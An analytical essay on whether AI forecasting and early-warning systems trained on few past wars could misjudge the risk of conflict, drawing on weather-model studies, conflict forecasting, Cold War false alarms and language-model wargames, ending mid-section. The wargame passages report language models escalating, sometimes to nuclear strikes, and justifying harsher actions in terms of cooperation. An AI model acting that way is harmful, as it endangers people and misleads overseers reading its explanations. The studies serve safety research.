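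The strength of the evidence can change too. Suppose troops mass on the border before 80 percent of wars but in only 4 percent of ordinary years without one, so that the evidence is 20 times as likely before a war. But in a crisis, governments often move troops as a precaution. If they do so in 40 percent of the crises that end without war, the evidence is only twice as likely before a war, and the correct estimate of the chance of war is 29 percent. A developer who updated the base rate but kept the peacetime value of the evidence would get 80 percent. Using peacetime figures in a crisis can therefore make a system greatly underestimate or overestimate the risk of war, depending on which figures its developers forget to change.

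A learned system could make both adjustments itself, without a special theory of crises. If its inputs include ultimatums, alerts and shots fired, and its training data include enough past crises, training will lead it to give higher estimates and put less weight on troop movements during a crisis.

It is hard to get enough examples. If a database held 400 crises and 17 percent of them became wars, it would contain 68 wars. A rule of thumb calls for ten events for each quantity a model estimates, so 68 wars would support a model with six or seven quantities, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI. In *Applying AI to Strategic Warning*, Balakrishnan, Knack and Clancy (2025) found that most collections of conflict data have dozens or hundreds of samples at best. They would like tens of thousands, but a collection that large would have to include many events much smaller than an international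 crisis.

Someone also has to decide when a crisis has begun. In the example, knowing that two countries are in a crisis multiplies the odds of war by about 1,000, far more than the news about the troops does. But Rao points out that the crisis database leaves out the many border incidents and provocations that ended without escalating. A system that applied the 17 percent rate to every such incident would greatly exaggerate the danger.

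### A weather model that had never seen a strong storm

There have been too few large wars for a controlled test of whether a learned system can handle an event worse than any in its training data. Weather records are far more extensive, and researchers have run that test on storms.

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, trained versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather. They trained one version on all the data from 1979 to 2015. For another, they deleted every sample in which air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure, so this removed roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 and above. It also removed a quarter of the data, so they trained a control version that lost a quarter of its samples at random but kept the strong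 storms. They tested all the versions on 20 cyclones of Category 5, the highest category, from 2018 to 2023.

The three versions forecast ordinary weather and weak cyclones about equally well. On the Category 5 storms, the full and control versions did fairly well, while the version trained without strong storms failed. In September 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds increased by 85 miles per hour within a day. The full and control versions forecast this strengthening, though about a day late. In every forecast from the version trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and its pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for five days. Category 5 begins below 970, so this version was forecasting a moderate Category 3 storm.

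When Sun and colleagues started the forecasts from storms already stronger than any tropical storm in the reduced training data, the model forecast that the storms would weaken towards the strengths in that data.

This is very close to the failure Scharre described. The model would have passed any check on ordinary weather, and nothing in its output marked the bad forecasts as doubtful. A simple check on the inputs could have flagged the storms that were already too strong, since no tropical sample in the training data had such low pressure. But it would have missed the storms that were still weak when the forecast began, when a warning is most useful.

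The rest of the experiment gives some support to the other side. Sun and colleagues also trained versions on data that left out strong cyclones from only one ocean region, either the western Pacific or the North Atlantic. These versions did much better on Category 5 storms in that region than the version trained without any strong cyclones. In the western Pacific, the version trained without strong storms from there matched the full version on 3 of 13 cyclones. It had apparently learned about strong storms from other oceans.

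The reduced data still contained plenty of strong storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help. Sun and colleagues attribute this to a difference in physics: heat from condensing water drives tropical cyclones, while contrasts between warm and cold air drive the storms outside the tropics. If conflict works in a similar way, a system could learn about a crisis between two nuclear rivals from crises between other rivals whose leaders faced similar choices, but it might learn very little from thousands of militia raids.

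### Later tests on record-breaking weather

Newer studies test AI weather models on real extremes without deleting anything from the training data. The first results seemed to confirm the worry. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) compared three leading AI models with the main European forecasting model, which calculates the weather from physical equations. Their test cases included 162,751 readings from 2020 that broke the heat record for that place and month.

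The AI models were mostly better at forecasting average weather, but the physics model was better at forecasting record heat, cold and wind. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which a record was broken, as though their forecasts had a soft ceiling. They also tended to be wrong about the same events, perhaps because they had learned from the same data, so checking one AI model against another would help a forecaster less than it might seem.

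*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) argued that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in the earlier study each give a single forecast, and training penalizes them for the square of their error. A model minimizes that penalty by forecasting the average of all the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. If there is a 20 percent chance of 40°C and an 80 percent chance of 30°C, it should forecast 32°C. It will never forecast 40°C in that situation, even if it has learned the right odds. A single run of the physics model gives one possible outcome, which will sometimes be the extreme one.

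Wessel and colleagues instead tested two newer AI models, WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, that produce a set of possible outcomes. They compared these with the physics model's sets of forecasts for 2022, with and without a standard statistical correction.

| Forecasting method | Heat records hotter than every forecast in the set | Records that occurred for every 100 forecast, three days ahead |
|---|---|---|
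| Physics model | 39–45% | 148 |
| Physics model with correction | 9–16% | 72 |
| WeatherNext2 | 9–17% | 97 |
| WeatherGen | 11–21% | about 95 |

The AI models missed far fewer records than the uncorrected physics model, and they forecast about the right number. Correcting the physics model cut its misses just as much, but also made it forecast too many records.

Which model does better also depends on the score. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used several scores to compare three single-forecast AI models with a physics model. Zhang also led the study that favoured physics. The physics model tended to win on scores that counted only the occasions when a record fell. But those scores ignore false alarms, so a model can do better on them by forecasting records too often. Scores that also counted false alarms generally favoured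 the AI models, whose errors were mostly missed records, while the physics model's errors were mostly false alarms. The scores of the two kinds of model differed mainly because of calibration, and much less because of how well each could tell extreme conditions from ordinary ones. Forecasters can correct poor calibration if they have enough past extremes to compare with the forecasts.

AI forecasting of tropical cyclones has progressed unevenly. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that the best AI model located storms better than the physics model did for about 90 percent of the 41 cyclones they compared from 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds. Developers first trained the model on a historical dataset that also understates cyclone winds, and later training on better data had not fully removed the error.

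These results refute the general claim that learned systems must fail on extreme events. But they are an easier test than the deleted storms, because a record temperature for Oslo in May is ordinary elsewhere, and the training data probably included similar heat. Other countries' records can't supply examples of nuclear war in the same way, because none contain one.

Conflict is also harder to learn than weather. Balakrishnan and colleagues point out that even a rare cyclone is an extension of ordinary storms, about which much is known, while rare political events have more complicated causes. A government that knows what its rival's warning system looks for can also hide those signs or fake them, whereas a cyclone doesn't change course because of a forecast. The failure in Sun and colleagues' experiment happened under much more favourable conditions than a system predicting conflict would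 face.

### How well conflict forecasting works

Forecasts of actual fighting are more direct evidence. Researchers in Uppsala and Oslo developed the best-known public system, VIEWS (the Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System). Its most detailed forecasts divide Africa and the Middle East into 13,110 squares about 55 kilometres across and estimate how many people will die in each square each month in fighting that involves a government.

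Fighting is rare in the data used in *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2026), with deaths in fewer than 0.4 percent of the monthly records. But there were more than four million records by late 2017, so that share could amount to about 17,000 examples. Their relevance is a bigger problem than their number, because most come from civil wars and insurgencies, and it is unclear how much a system can learn from those about a standoff between two major powers.

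In 2023 the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) launched a forecasting competition, described in *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025). Thirteen teams entered 23 models. They had to forecast both the number of deaths and the uncertainty around it, so that a small chance of a disaster would show up in the forecast.

*From newswire to nexus* (Croicu and von der Maase, 2025) reports that most models in the leading competitions fail to outperform a crude method, which assumes that the coming months will look like a random draw from the past year in the same place. Mittermaier and colleagues' entry did consistently outperform several benchmarks of this kind, up to a year ahead. The margins were tiny, partly because every method gets the many peaceful squares right. When Mittermaier and colleagues repeated the comparison only for countries and years with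 some violence, their models were clearly ahead.

Neural networks have improved on some earlier systems. In *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting*, von der Maase (2025) built one called HydraNet that uses only records of past deaths. The main score was average precision, which is higher when more of the squares ranked near the top for forecast risk saw fighting. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one would score about 0.005 on these data. Assuming no change from the last known month scored 0.13. On the years 2016 to 2018, the 2020 version of VIEWS scored 0.272 and HydraNet scored 0.304.

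HydraNet did worse on the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 for fighting, 0 for none). Lower is better, and HydraNet scored 0.009, against 0.005 for VIEWS and 0.007 for assuming no change. With fighting in about one square in 200, a forecast of zero risk everywhere would have scored about 0.005. HydraNet therefore ranked places by danger well, but its probabilities were poor. One likely reason is that von der Maase trained it with a penalty that prioritizes rare events, which can distort probabilities much as rebalanced data can.

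Its ranking also got worse with time. Average precision started at about 0.6 and fell below 0.25 by the end of the three-year forecast.

All these scores depend heavily on violence already under way. A forecaster who expects next month to resemble this month will usually be right about an ongoing civil war, but will be wrong at the start and end of every war. Models that rely on past deaths have the same weakness, because a country at peace has no recent deaths to extrapolate from. Croicu and von der Maase say that such models cannot forecast when new conflicts will appear. Mittermaier and colleagues write that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when fighting will break out. Policymakers hardly need help finding those places. Balakrishnan and colleagues remark that few policymakers would need a model to learn that Denmark will probably be more stable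 than Niger.

News reports might contain signs that death counts lack. Croicu and von der Maase tested this on 25 pairs of warring parties, such as a government and a rebel group. They compiled long monthly digests from more than 270,000 news articles and trained language models to forecast whether the violence would escalate, decline, stay level or stop. In forecasts one month ahead, the better models scored almost twice as high as a strong benchmark based on the past year. They were still better at three months, but the advantage had almost disappeared at six.

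This is progress on a harder problem than forecasting that a war will continue. But the 25 pairs were those that appeared most often in the news, so the experiment did not test outbreaks of war between countries at peace. The largest model in the study, Mistral 7B, did worse than the benchmark at every distance. Croicu and von der Maase could not explain why, and they lacked the computing power to tune it. Mistral 7B is also far smaller than the leading language models of late 2026, so its poor results are weak evidence about what those models can do.

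Companies sometimes report more impressive results. Balakrishnan and colleagues mention that the company Rhombus Power reportedly used AI to predict Russia's invasion of Ukraine. One correct forecast is weak evidence unless the company also publishes how often it predicted invasions that never happened.

The forecasting record supports premise 3 only for the moment when a tense but peaceful relationship turns violent, which is also when a flash war would begin. Once fighting has started, learned systems have much more information to use, and some clearly beat simple rules.

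### Simulated crises as training data

If there are too few real crises to train on, developers could invent more. Weather researchers already do something similar. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) took Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022, and looked for small changes in the starting weather that would make it hit the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. A computer repeatedly adjusted the starting weather to bring the simulated storm closer to that outcome. The resulting storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a minimum pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. The method also worked for four other hurricanes.

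Hakim and Agrawal say such storms could be used as training data, and KIT (2026), the German university where Zhang works, also suggests adding simulated extremes to the data for AI weather models. This is reasonable because forecasters can test a weather model against real weather every day. A simulated storm may be wrong in its details, but the model that produced it has a long record of success on ordinary storms.

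Balakrishnan and colleagues propose a conflict simulation that would combine real and artificial data and run thousands of times to explore how a war might break out. It comes last in their three-stage plan, after years of work on better data. They admit that individuals' decisions are very hard to model, and give the example of the fruit seller who set himself on fire and triggered the Arab Spring.

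The designers of a simulated crisis have to supply rules for how leaders respond to threats. Suppose they assume that a government responds to a rival's mobilization by mobilizing too 60 percent of the time, and that war follows three such responses in a row. War then breaks out in 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22 percent, of the simulated crises. If real governments respond in kind only 30 percent of the time, the true figure is 2.7 percent. A system trained on the simulation would overstate the risk of war by a factor of eight.

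Running the simulation a million times would make the estimate of 22 percent more precise, but it would not test the designers' guess about how governments respond, and every simulated war depends on that one guess. This makes simulated data risky in a way that a small set of real crises is not, because the large number of cases makes it easy to overlook how little anyone knows.

Wargames with human players avoid part of this problem, because the players' decisions can surprise the designers. But the designers still choose the scenario, the available moves and what each side knows, and the players know that nobody will die. Games probably also reach the brink of war more often than real crises do, since a game in which the dispute ends on the first move gives the players little to do. A developer who trained a system on these games would have to correct for this, which requires knowing how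 often similar real crises lead to war. Language models can now play the leaders too, which makes games cheap to run, but the models' own tendencies then also shape the results.

Simulation is more trustworthy where physics determines the outcome, as with a missile's path or its appearance on radar. It can also help find faults. If a warning system reports an attack in a simulated crisis that contains none, its developers have found a problem they can start fixing without knowing how common such crises are. Passing the same simulation would be much weaker evidence that the system is safe, because a real crisis may differ in ways nobody thought to simulate.

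## Missed attacks, false alarms and which of them leads to war

A system that underestimates the risk of war ought to make its users calmer. If a rival moves tanks towards a border and the software estimates the chance of an invasion at 1 in 10,000, a government that trusts the estimate has little reason to mobilize. A shortage of wars in the training data mostly pushes estimates down, unless developers overcorrect for it. So the argument from rare events seems to imply that governments will use too little force.

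Premise 4 is the opposite claim, that misjudgement makes the use of force more likely, so the argument needs a mechanism to connect the two. A system might underestimate how strongly a rival will react to moves by the system's own side. It might miss the signs of an attack until leaders have to act in haste. Or it might fail unpredictably in new conditions and report attacks that are not happening.

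### Underestimating how a rival will react

A government that underestimates the chance that a rival is already planning to attack will be too relaxed. Underestimating a different risk, that the rival will attack in response to something, may make it reckless.

Suppose a government is considering a large military exercise near a rival's border, and thinks a war would be 200 times as bad as the exercise is useful. It should go ahead only if the chance of provoking a war is below 0.5 percent. If the true chance is 2 percent and its software estimates 0.1 percent, the government will hold an exercise it should have cancelled. A system could easily make this error, because countries hold exercises every year and their rivals only protest. Thousands of such cases would contain little information about how a rival behaves when its leaders already expect an attack.

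Human analysts may have made this mistake in 1983. That November, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. In *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, Jones, Blanton and Harper (2015) published a formerly top-secret report on the episode, which a White House advisory board had completed in 1990. In the wider manoeuvres that included Able Archer, 170 flights under radio silence carried 19,000 American soldiers to Europe. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads. The Soviets moved nuclear weapons by helicopter to the units that would fire them, and suspended all flights except those collecting intelligence, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat.

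In an official 1984 estimate, US analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not see a genuine danger of imminent conflict. The board thought this was overconfident and that the analysts, knowing the United States would not start a war, had wrongly assumed Soviet leaders knew it too. But other documents from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, suggest that some Soviet leaders were exaggerating their fear, partly to stop the United States from deploying new missiles in Western Europe, which would support the analysts' conclusion.

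If the board was right, NATO ran a risk it did not know about. But a low estimate of the danger also helped end the episode. Leonard Perroots, intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, learned that Soviet forces were moving to an unusual level of alert but chose not to raise the Western alert level in response. The board called this decision "fortuitous, if ill-informed", because nobody had told him that the Soviet fear might be real. A better-informed officer might have been more alarmed and done more harm.

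This mechanism follows directly from a shortage of wars in the data, since it requires only an underestimate. It explains a provocation that officials plan months ahead better than it explains a flash war. For it to produce a flash war, software would also have to propose moves during the crisis, with little time for anyone to consider how the rival would interpret them.

### Warnings that come too late

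On the morning of 7 December 1941, two US Army privates in Hawaii picked up at least 50 Japanese aircraft on their radar, 137 miles away and on their way to Pearl Harbor. According to War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue*, one of them tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the aircraft to headquarters, which replied that they were American bombers. The people who received the report thought an attack was too unlikely to be the explanation.

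The missed warning made the attack more damaging but did not cause the war, because Japan had already decided to strike. Missing a real attack can only change what the victim does next, so this mechanism works only if leaders who find out late respond more violently than they would have with more time.

*Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023), a study for the US State Department, describes how that might happen. A leader hears that one nuclear base is under attack and believes the enemy could disable the country's defences within minutes. The leader may assume the worst and order a nuclear response before anyone knows whether the attack extends beyond that base.

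The danger depends more on the weapons than on the software. A country that can still retaliate after a surprise attack has less reason to hurry, even if its warning comes late. McDonnell and colleagues suggest using AI to hide and protect nuclear forces, so that leaders feel less pressure to use them before losing them. Late warnings could make a war much worse, but they are unlikely to cause one.

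### How a crisis changes what an alarm means

A false alarm can lead to force without any decision by an enemy to attack. Suppose a detector catches 99 percent of attacks and gives a false alarm in only 0.1 percent of checks when there is no attack. The chance that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Bayes' rule gives:

chance that an alarm is real = 0.99p / (0.99p + f(1 − p))

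Here p is the chance of an attack before the alarm, and f is the false-alarm rate.

On a quiet day, p might be 1 in 100,000. Ten million checks would then include 100 attacks. The detector would catch 99 of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its alarms would be real. In a severe crisis, p might be 1 in 100. Then 10,000 checks would produce 99 real alarms and about 10 false ones, so about 91 percent of the alarms would be real.

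A crisis could also raise the false-alarm rate, f, because forces move in unusual ways and the two sides may jam each other's signals. If f rises to 5 percent, the same 10,000 checks produce 495 false alarms.

| Situation | Chance of attack beforehand | False-alarm rate | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet day | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1% |
| Crisis, detector as reliable as before | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 91% |
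| Crisis, detector less reliable | 1 in 100 | 5% | 17% |

As with the troop movements, the error depends on which peacetime figures the system still uses. If the last row describes the true situation, a system that keeps both figures will estimate 1 percent, while one that updates only the chance of attack will estimate 91 percent.

It is easy to make the mistake of updating only the chance of attack, because everyone can see the crisis but nobody can measure how often a detector fails in one until it has been through several. An officer who knows the machine has an excellent record and hears an alarm in a week when war seems possible could easily conclude that the alarm is probably real. The exaggeration would then come from the officer rather than the software. An estimate of 91 percent might still be below the threshold for launching missiles, but it would be more than enough to put bombers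 on alert.

McDonnell and colleagues give two examples of how a system's false-alarm rate might rise. It could lose contact with several sensors because of a technical fault and wrongly flag the loss as a likely attack. Or it could misread an event whose meaning has changed. A massive cyberattack in peacetime might look like grounds for a nuclear response, but in a war that has already killed thousands, an enemy that chooses a cyberattack over another missile strike may be trying to de-escalate. A system trained on peacetime data might miss this and recommend nuclear retaliation.

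These examples are hypothetical. The best evidence on false alarms comes from the Cold War, when warning systems followed rules that engineers had written.

### Petrov's decision in 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner earlier that month, killing 269 people, and the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. A siren sounded, and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". According to BBC News' *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which draws on an interview with him, the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". It then reported four more missiles.

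Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out what had probably happened. The satellite looked at the American missile fields from a very low angle, which its designers had chosen so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, the sun lined up with the satellite and a missile base in Montana. High clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, where it resembled the hot gas behind a missile. The number of reported missiles rose to five as different clouds reflected the light.

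The satellites had joined the warning network only that year, and a computer program meant to filter out such reflections failed. The system had no training data, but it met conditions its designers had not prepared it for, and a learned system might go wrong for much the same reason.

Petrov doubted the alert partly because it showed so few missiles and the satellites were new. Radar operators also told him they had detected no missiles. The alert had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, which made him more suspicious because he was not sure that was possible. His instructions were to rely on the computer, but he phoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. After 23 minutes without an explosion, he knew he had been right. He later said that he had thought the odds of a real attack were 50-50.

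Petrov's low expectation of this kind of attack helped him. If an officer thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of an American attack that night, and that only one attack in 100 would begin with five missiles, then the chance of a five-missile attack before any alarm is 1 in 100,000. If the detector in the example above is working at its peacetime false-alarm rate, an alarm showing five missiles has only about a 1 percent chance of being real. Petrov thought a real attack was more likely than that, but much less likely than the computer's rating would have justified.

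Similar reasoning had helped in 1960, when a radar in Greenland mistook the rising moon for a large Soviet missile attack. Sweeney (2022) points out in *Alert showed 5 US nukes inbound* that an attack made little sense because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was visiting New York. In both cases, a system that gave proper weight to the rarity of nuclear attacks would have supported the right decision, which counts against the argument from rare events.

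It is less clear how close the 1983 alarm came to causing a war. BBC News describes Soviet retaliation as almost certain if Petrov had passed the warning on. But Forden and colleagues think the warnings may have gone to the General Staff automatically, in which case others could also have stopped a response. Russia's UN mission later said, according to RFE/RL, that neither country would consider using nuclear weapons on the basis of data from a single system. Russia had an interest in saying so, although the radars could have contradicted the satellite. Petrov was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that his colleagues would therefore have reported an attack.

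### The NORAD false alarms of 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed an all-out Soviet strike on command centres, bombers and missiles (Wright, 2015, *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*), so Petrov's point about five missiles would not have helped the officers on duty.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) recounts that night. Colonel William Odom woke President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to tell him that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski knew the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Odom called again to say the number was 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski planned to phone Carter, Odom called a third time to say other warning systems had detected no launches.

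A test scenario appeared on the live warning display. NORAD's commander reported after months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the failure (Hartinger, 1980). They never established whether a person or a computer had caused it.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown sent Carter a reassuring account, attached to Odom's memo *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Brown wrote that officers had noticed anomalies within a minute and correctly dismissed the attack in less than six minutes. One anomaly was that the display showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have tracked them detected none. Documents that the National Security Archive published later are hard to reconcile with Brown's account, because they indicate that NORAD concluded an attack was under way eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles.

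The next serious false alarms came in June 1980. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, although NORAD told the command post by phone that it had no sign of a launch.

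A faulty chip was changing zeros to twos in the messages that gave the number of missiles. The numbers changed at random and differed between command posts, so officers concluded within minutes that they were false. Three days later, NORAD deliberately reproduced the fault, and the bomber crews started their engines again.

Hart and Goldwater said the United States had been nowhere near nuclear war, because people had evaluated the bad data correctly. But GAO (1985), Congress's auditor, testified that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan argues that officials might have been more nervous if relations with Moscow had been worse, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time. The Bayes calculation supports his argument, because the same alarm is more convincing when people already think an attack is possible.

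False alarms were common. Between January 1979 and June 1980, US officers held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America and 3,703 more about routine matters such as harmless heat sources. None involved an attack, so anyone who assumed that every alarm was false would have been right each time.

The same habit could be disastrous in a real attack. Hart and Goldwater wondered whether the command posts could have handled a genuine attack that began while they were still looking for the source of the bad data. Frequent false alarms can therefore lead to a missed warning, even if the detector works perfectly when the attack comes.

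### VRYAN, a Soviet model of the risk of attack

The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, also used a computer model to judge whether the United States might strike first. The model was called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack", and was part of a larger effort to look for signs of American preparations. Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* quotes a Soviet official who told East German intelligence in 1984 why this effort was needed. He said an enemy could begin a war in so many ways that nobody could tell in advance which it would choose.

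Jones and colleagues describe a database of 40,000 weighted military, political and economic factors, including reports from agents abroad. VRYAN combined these into a measure of Soviet power, with American power fixed at 100. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and dangerously inferior below 40. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45.

The designers had no past cases from which to estimate the chance of an attack, so a figure of 45 did not mean a 45 percent chance. They assumed instead that the United States might attack if it became much stronger than the Soviet Union, and they reportedly chose factors they thought had been decisive in the Second World War. Under these assumptions, every year of Soviet economic decline made an American attack look more likely, though the United States had no intention of launching one.

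So a lack of relevant wars does not always make a system understate the danger. Without data, the system depends on its designers' theory, and the KGB's theory was alarming. VRYAN is weaker evidence that such a system can make war more likely, because it is unclear how much the model influenced Soviet leaders, who had other reasons to fear an attack. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, doubted that Soviet computer projects would work at all.

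### The case for AI in early warning

Better sensors and software might have prevented several of these alarms. The year after Petrov's alarm, the Soviet Union apparently began using a backup satellite in a different orbit, so that at least one satellite would always have a reflection-free view of the American missile fields. Forden and colleagues add that the Russians improved their filters and spent more than 15 years collecting data on natural phenomena that can confuse a warning system.

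A learning system could train on these harmless events as well as on missile tests. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends using AI for narrow questions that suit it and having people interpret an adversary's intent.

Data fusion, or combining information from several sensors, could help even more. In the crisis example, an alarm from one detector was only 17 percent likely to be real. If a second detector, equally good but with independent errors, also raises an alarm, the chance of a real attack rises to about 80 percent, and if it detects nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2 percent. Petrov and the officers at NORAD made this comparison themselves, under great pressure, by checking whether other sensors had detected the missiles. Software could do it within seconds and might filter out such a false alarm before officers saw it.

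The calculation works only if the errors are independent. In November 1979 the same false attack appeared at three headquarters, but all three were receiving it from NORAD's computers, so their agreement added no evidence that the attack was real.

Sensor fusion can also cause missed attacks. If two sensors each independently detect 90 percent of attacks, a system that raises an alarm only when both do will detect 81 percent. War on the Rocks reports that insiders call this problem "the silent sensor syndrome". A system that weighs each sensor's evidence would miss fewer attacks than one that requires agreement, but its designers would still have to choose between missing more attacks and raising more false alarms.

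AI could also help leaders make better use of the half hour before a missile arrives. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that carrying out an order to respond would take 5 to 15 minutes, leaving 15 to 25 minutes to detect the attack, assess it and choose a response. AI might speed up the assessment and the transmission of orders, or detect preparations well before a launch. At the start of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, at least 36 hours passed between a spy plane photographing Soviet forces and analysts alerting senior officials. McDonnell and colleagues caution that poor training data or misplaced trust in the system could cancel out many of these benefits.

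### When faster warnings make a crisis worse

Leaders might use the extra minutes to check the warning, or they might take precautions sooner, which a rival could misread. In RSIS's examples, a deployment meant to keep options open may look like preparation for an attack, and extra surveillance may look like a search for targets. When China held exercises around Taiwan in May 2024, other governments could not be sure whether it was sending a political message or preparing to fight, and detecting the ships an hour earlier would not have told them.

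The NORAD alarms led to precautions within minutes. In November 1979, ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which the president would command a nuclear war, without him on board. In June 1980, an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander confirmed there was no threat, because the procedure for a possible attack was still running.

Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might detect an American alert and respond with one of their own. An official replied that he hoped the Soviet Union had safeguards as good as America's. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, complained to Carter that the November alarm had been "fraught with a tremendous danger". But he complained after American newspapers had reported the alarm, and it is unclear whether Soviet intelligence had noticed anything at the time. These cases show that a false alarm can cause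 visible military activity, but they don't establish that a rival would respond to it.

Some precautions are also worth the risk. Hart and Goldwater defended starting the bombers' engines because aircraft on the ground would have had only minutes to escape a real attack. RSIS suggests that leaders ask whether the other side can see a response and whether they can reverse it. By that test, having crews wait in parked bombers is a safer response than sending up an airborne command post.

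After June 1980, Strategic Air Command stopped requiring its duty officer to alert the bombers at any sign of a missile attack. He usually had to compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors first. If AI detects a possible attack three minutes sooner, there is time for a check like this without delaying the bombers. McDonnell and colleagues worry that each country will instead try to decide faster than its rivals, which may leave all of them with less time to think.

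## Language models trained on writing about war

Unlike the systems discussed so far, which learn from records of events or sensor readings, language models learn from text, including histories, news reports, memoirs, military doctrine and novels. People almost certainly write more about a month of war than about a year of peace, so Premise 2, that the training data contain few or no wars, looks wrong for language models. If their training data bias them, they may overestimate the risk of escalation rather than underestimate it, as statistical models might.

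### A few wars described many times

Ten thousand accounts of July 1914 still describe one crisis, so more writing about war doesn't increase the small number of separate cases.

Writing about crises overrepresents the ones that became wars. Suppose that 17 of every 100 crises become full-scale wars, as in the crisis database, and that authors write 50 pages about each of those and one page about each of the others. Then 850 of every 933 pages, or 91 percent, are about crises that led to full-scale war. In effect, the authors have oversampled war, as developers do deliberately when they rebalance a dataset. But nobody knows by how much, so developers can't apply King and Zeng's correction.

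The factor of 50 is invented, and a language model does not estimate risks by counting pages. Its training text probably also includes the fact that most crises end without war. After the first stage of training, developers usually add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the model's answers and further training favours the kind they prefer. This tends to discourage violent suggestions. We therefore can't predict from the mix of texts how a model will behave in a crisis, and researchers have tried to find out by letting models run imaginary countries.

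### The first crisis games

Rivera and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment in 2024. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes its design. In each simulation, one language model played all eight countries, which responded to each other over 14 simulated days by choosing from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. The experiment tested five models from three starting points: a neutral one, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly and unpredictably. GPT-4-Base, the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), escalated most.

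However, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that the models took more peaceful actions than escalatory ones, and that violent or nuclear actions were rare. It also reports that Xu and colleagues found similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

Also in 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. But Lamparth and colleagues wrote that the models' responses "can be more aggressive" and depend heavily on the scenario, as quoted in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026).

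Later experiments suggest that both results can change with the model's settings and prompt. Elbaum and Panter repeated a version of Rivera's game with Mistral 7B, a small model with little safety training. Lowering its temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 1 to 0.01 cut the average escalation score by 48 percent. Adding fewer than 50 words that asked the model to think privately about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and stopped the nuclear attacks. They concluded that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But if such a short instruction can reduce escalation this much, a careless or hawkish prompt might increase it just as easily.

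The contrast with people has also become less clear. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six recent models the same briefings and menus of actions that groups of students had used in four classroom simulations, including ones about Taiwan and the Arctic. The models matched the students on 25 to 54 percent of decisions in the first round and 16 to 33 percent in the second. Yet both students and models chose more severe actions in the second round, and the students' severity was in the middle of the models' range. Students aren't experts, but their choices suggest that some of the escalation comes from the exercise itself. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability, so someone who read only the explanations could miss how much harsher the actions had become.

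### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

Payne, of King's College London, ran the most widely discussed of the recent experiments. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

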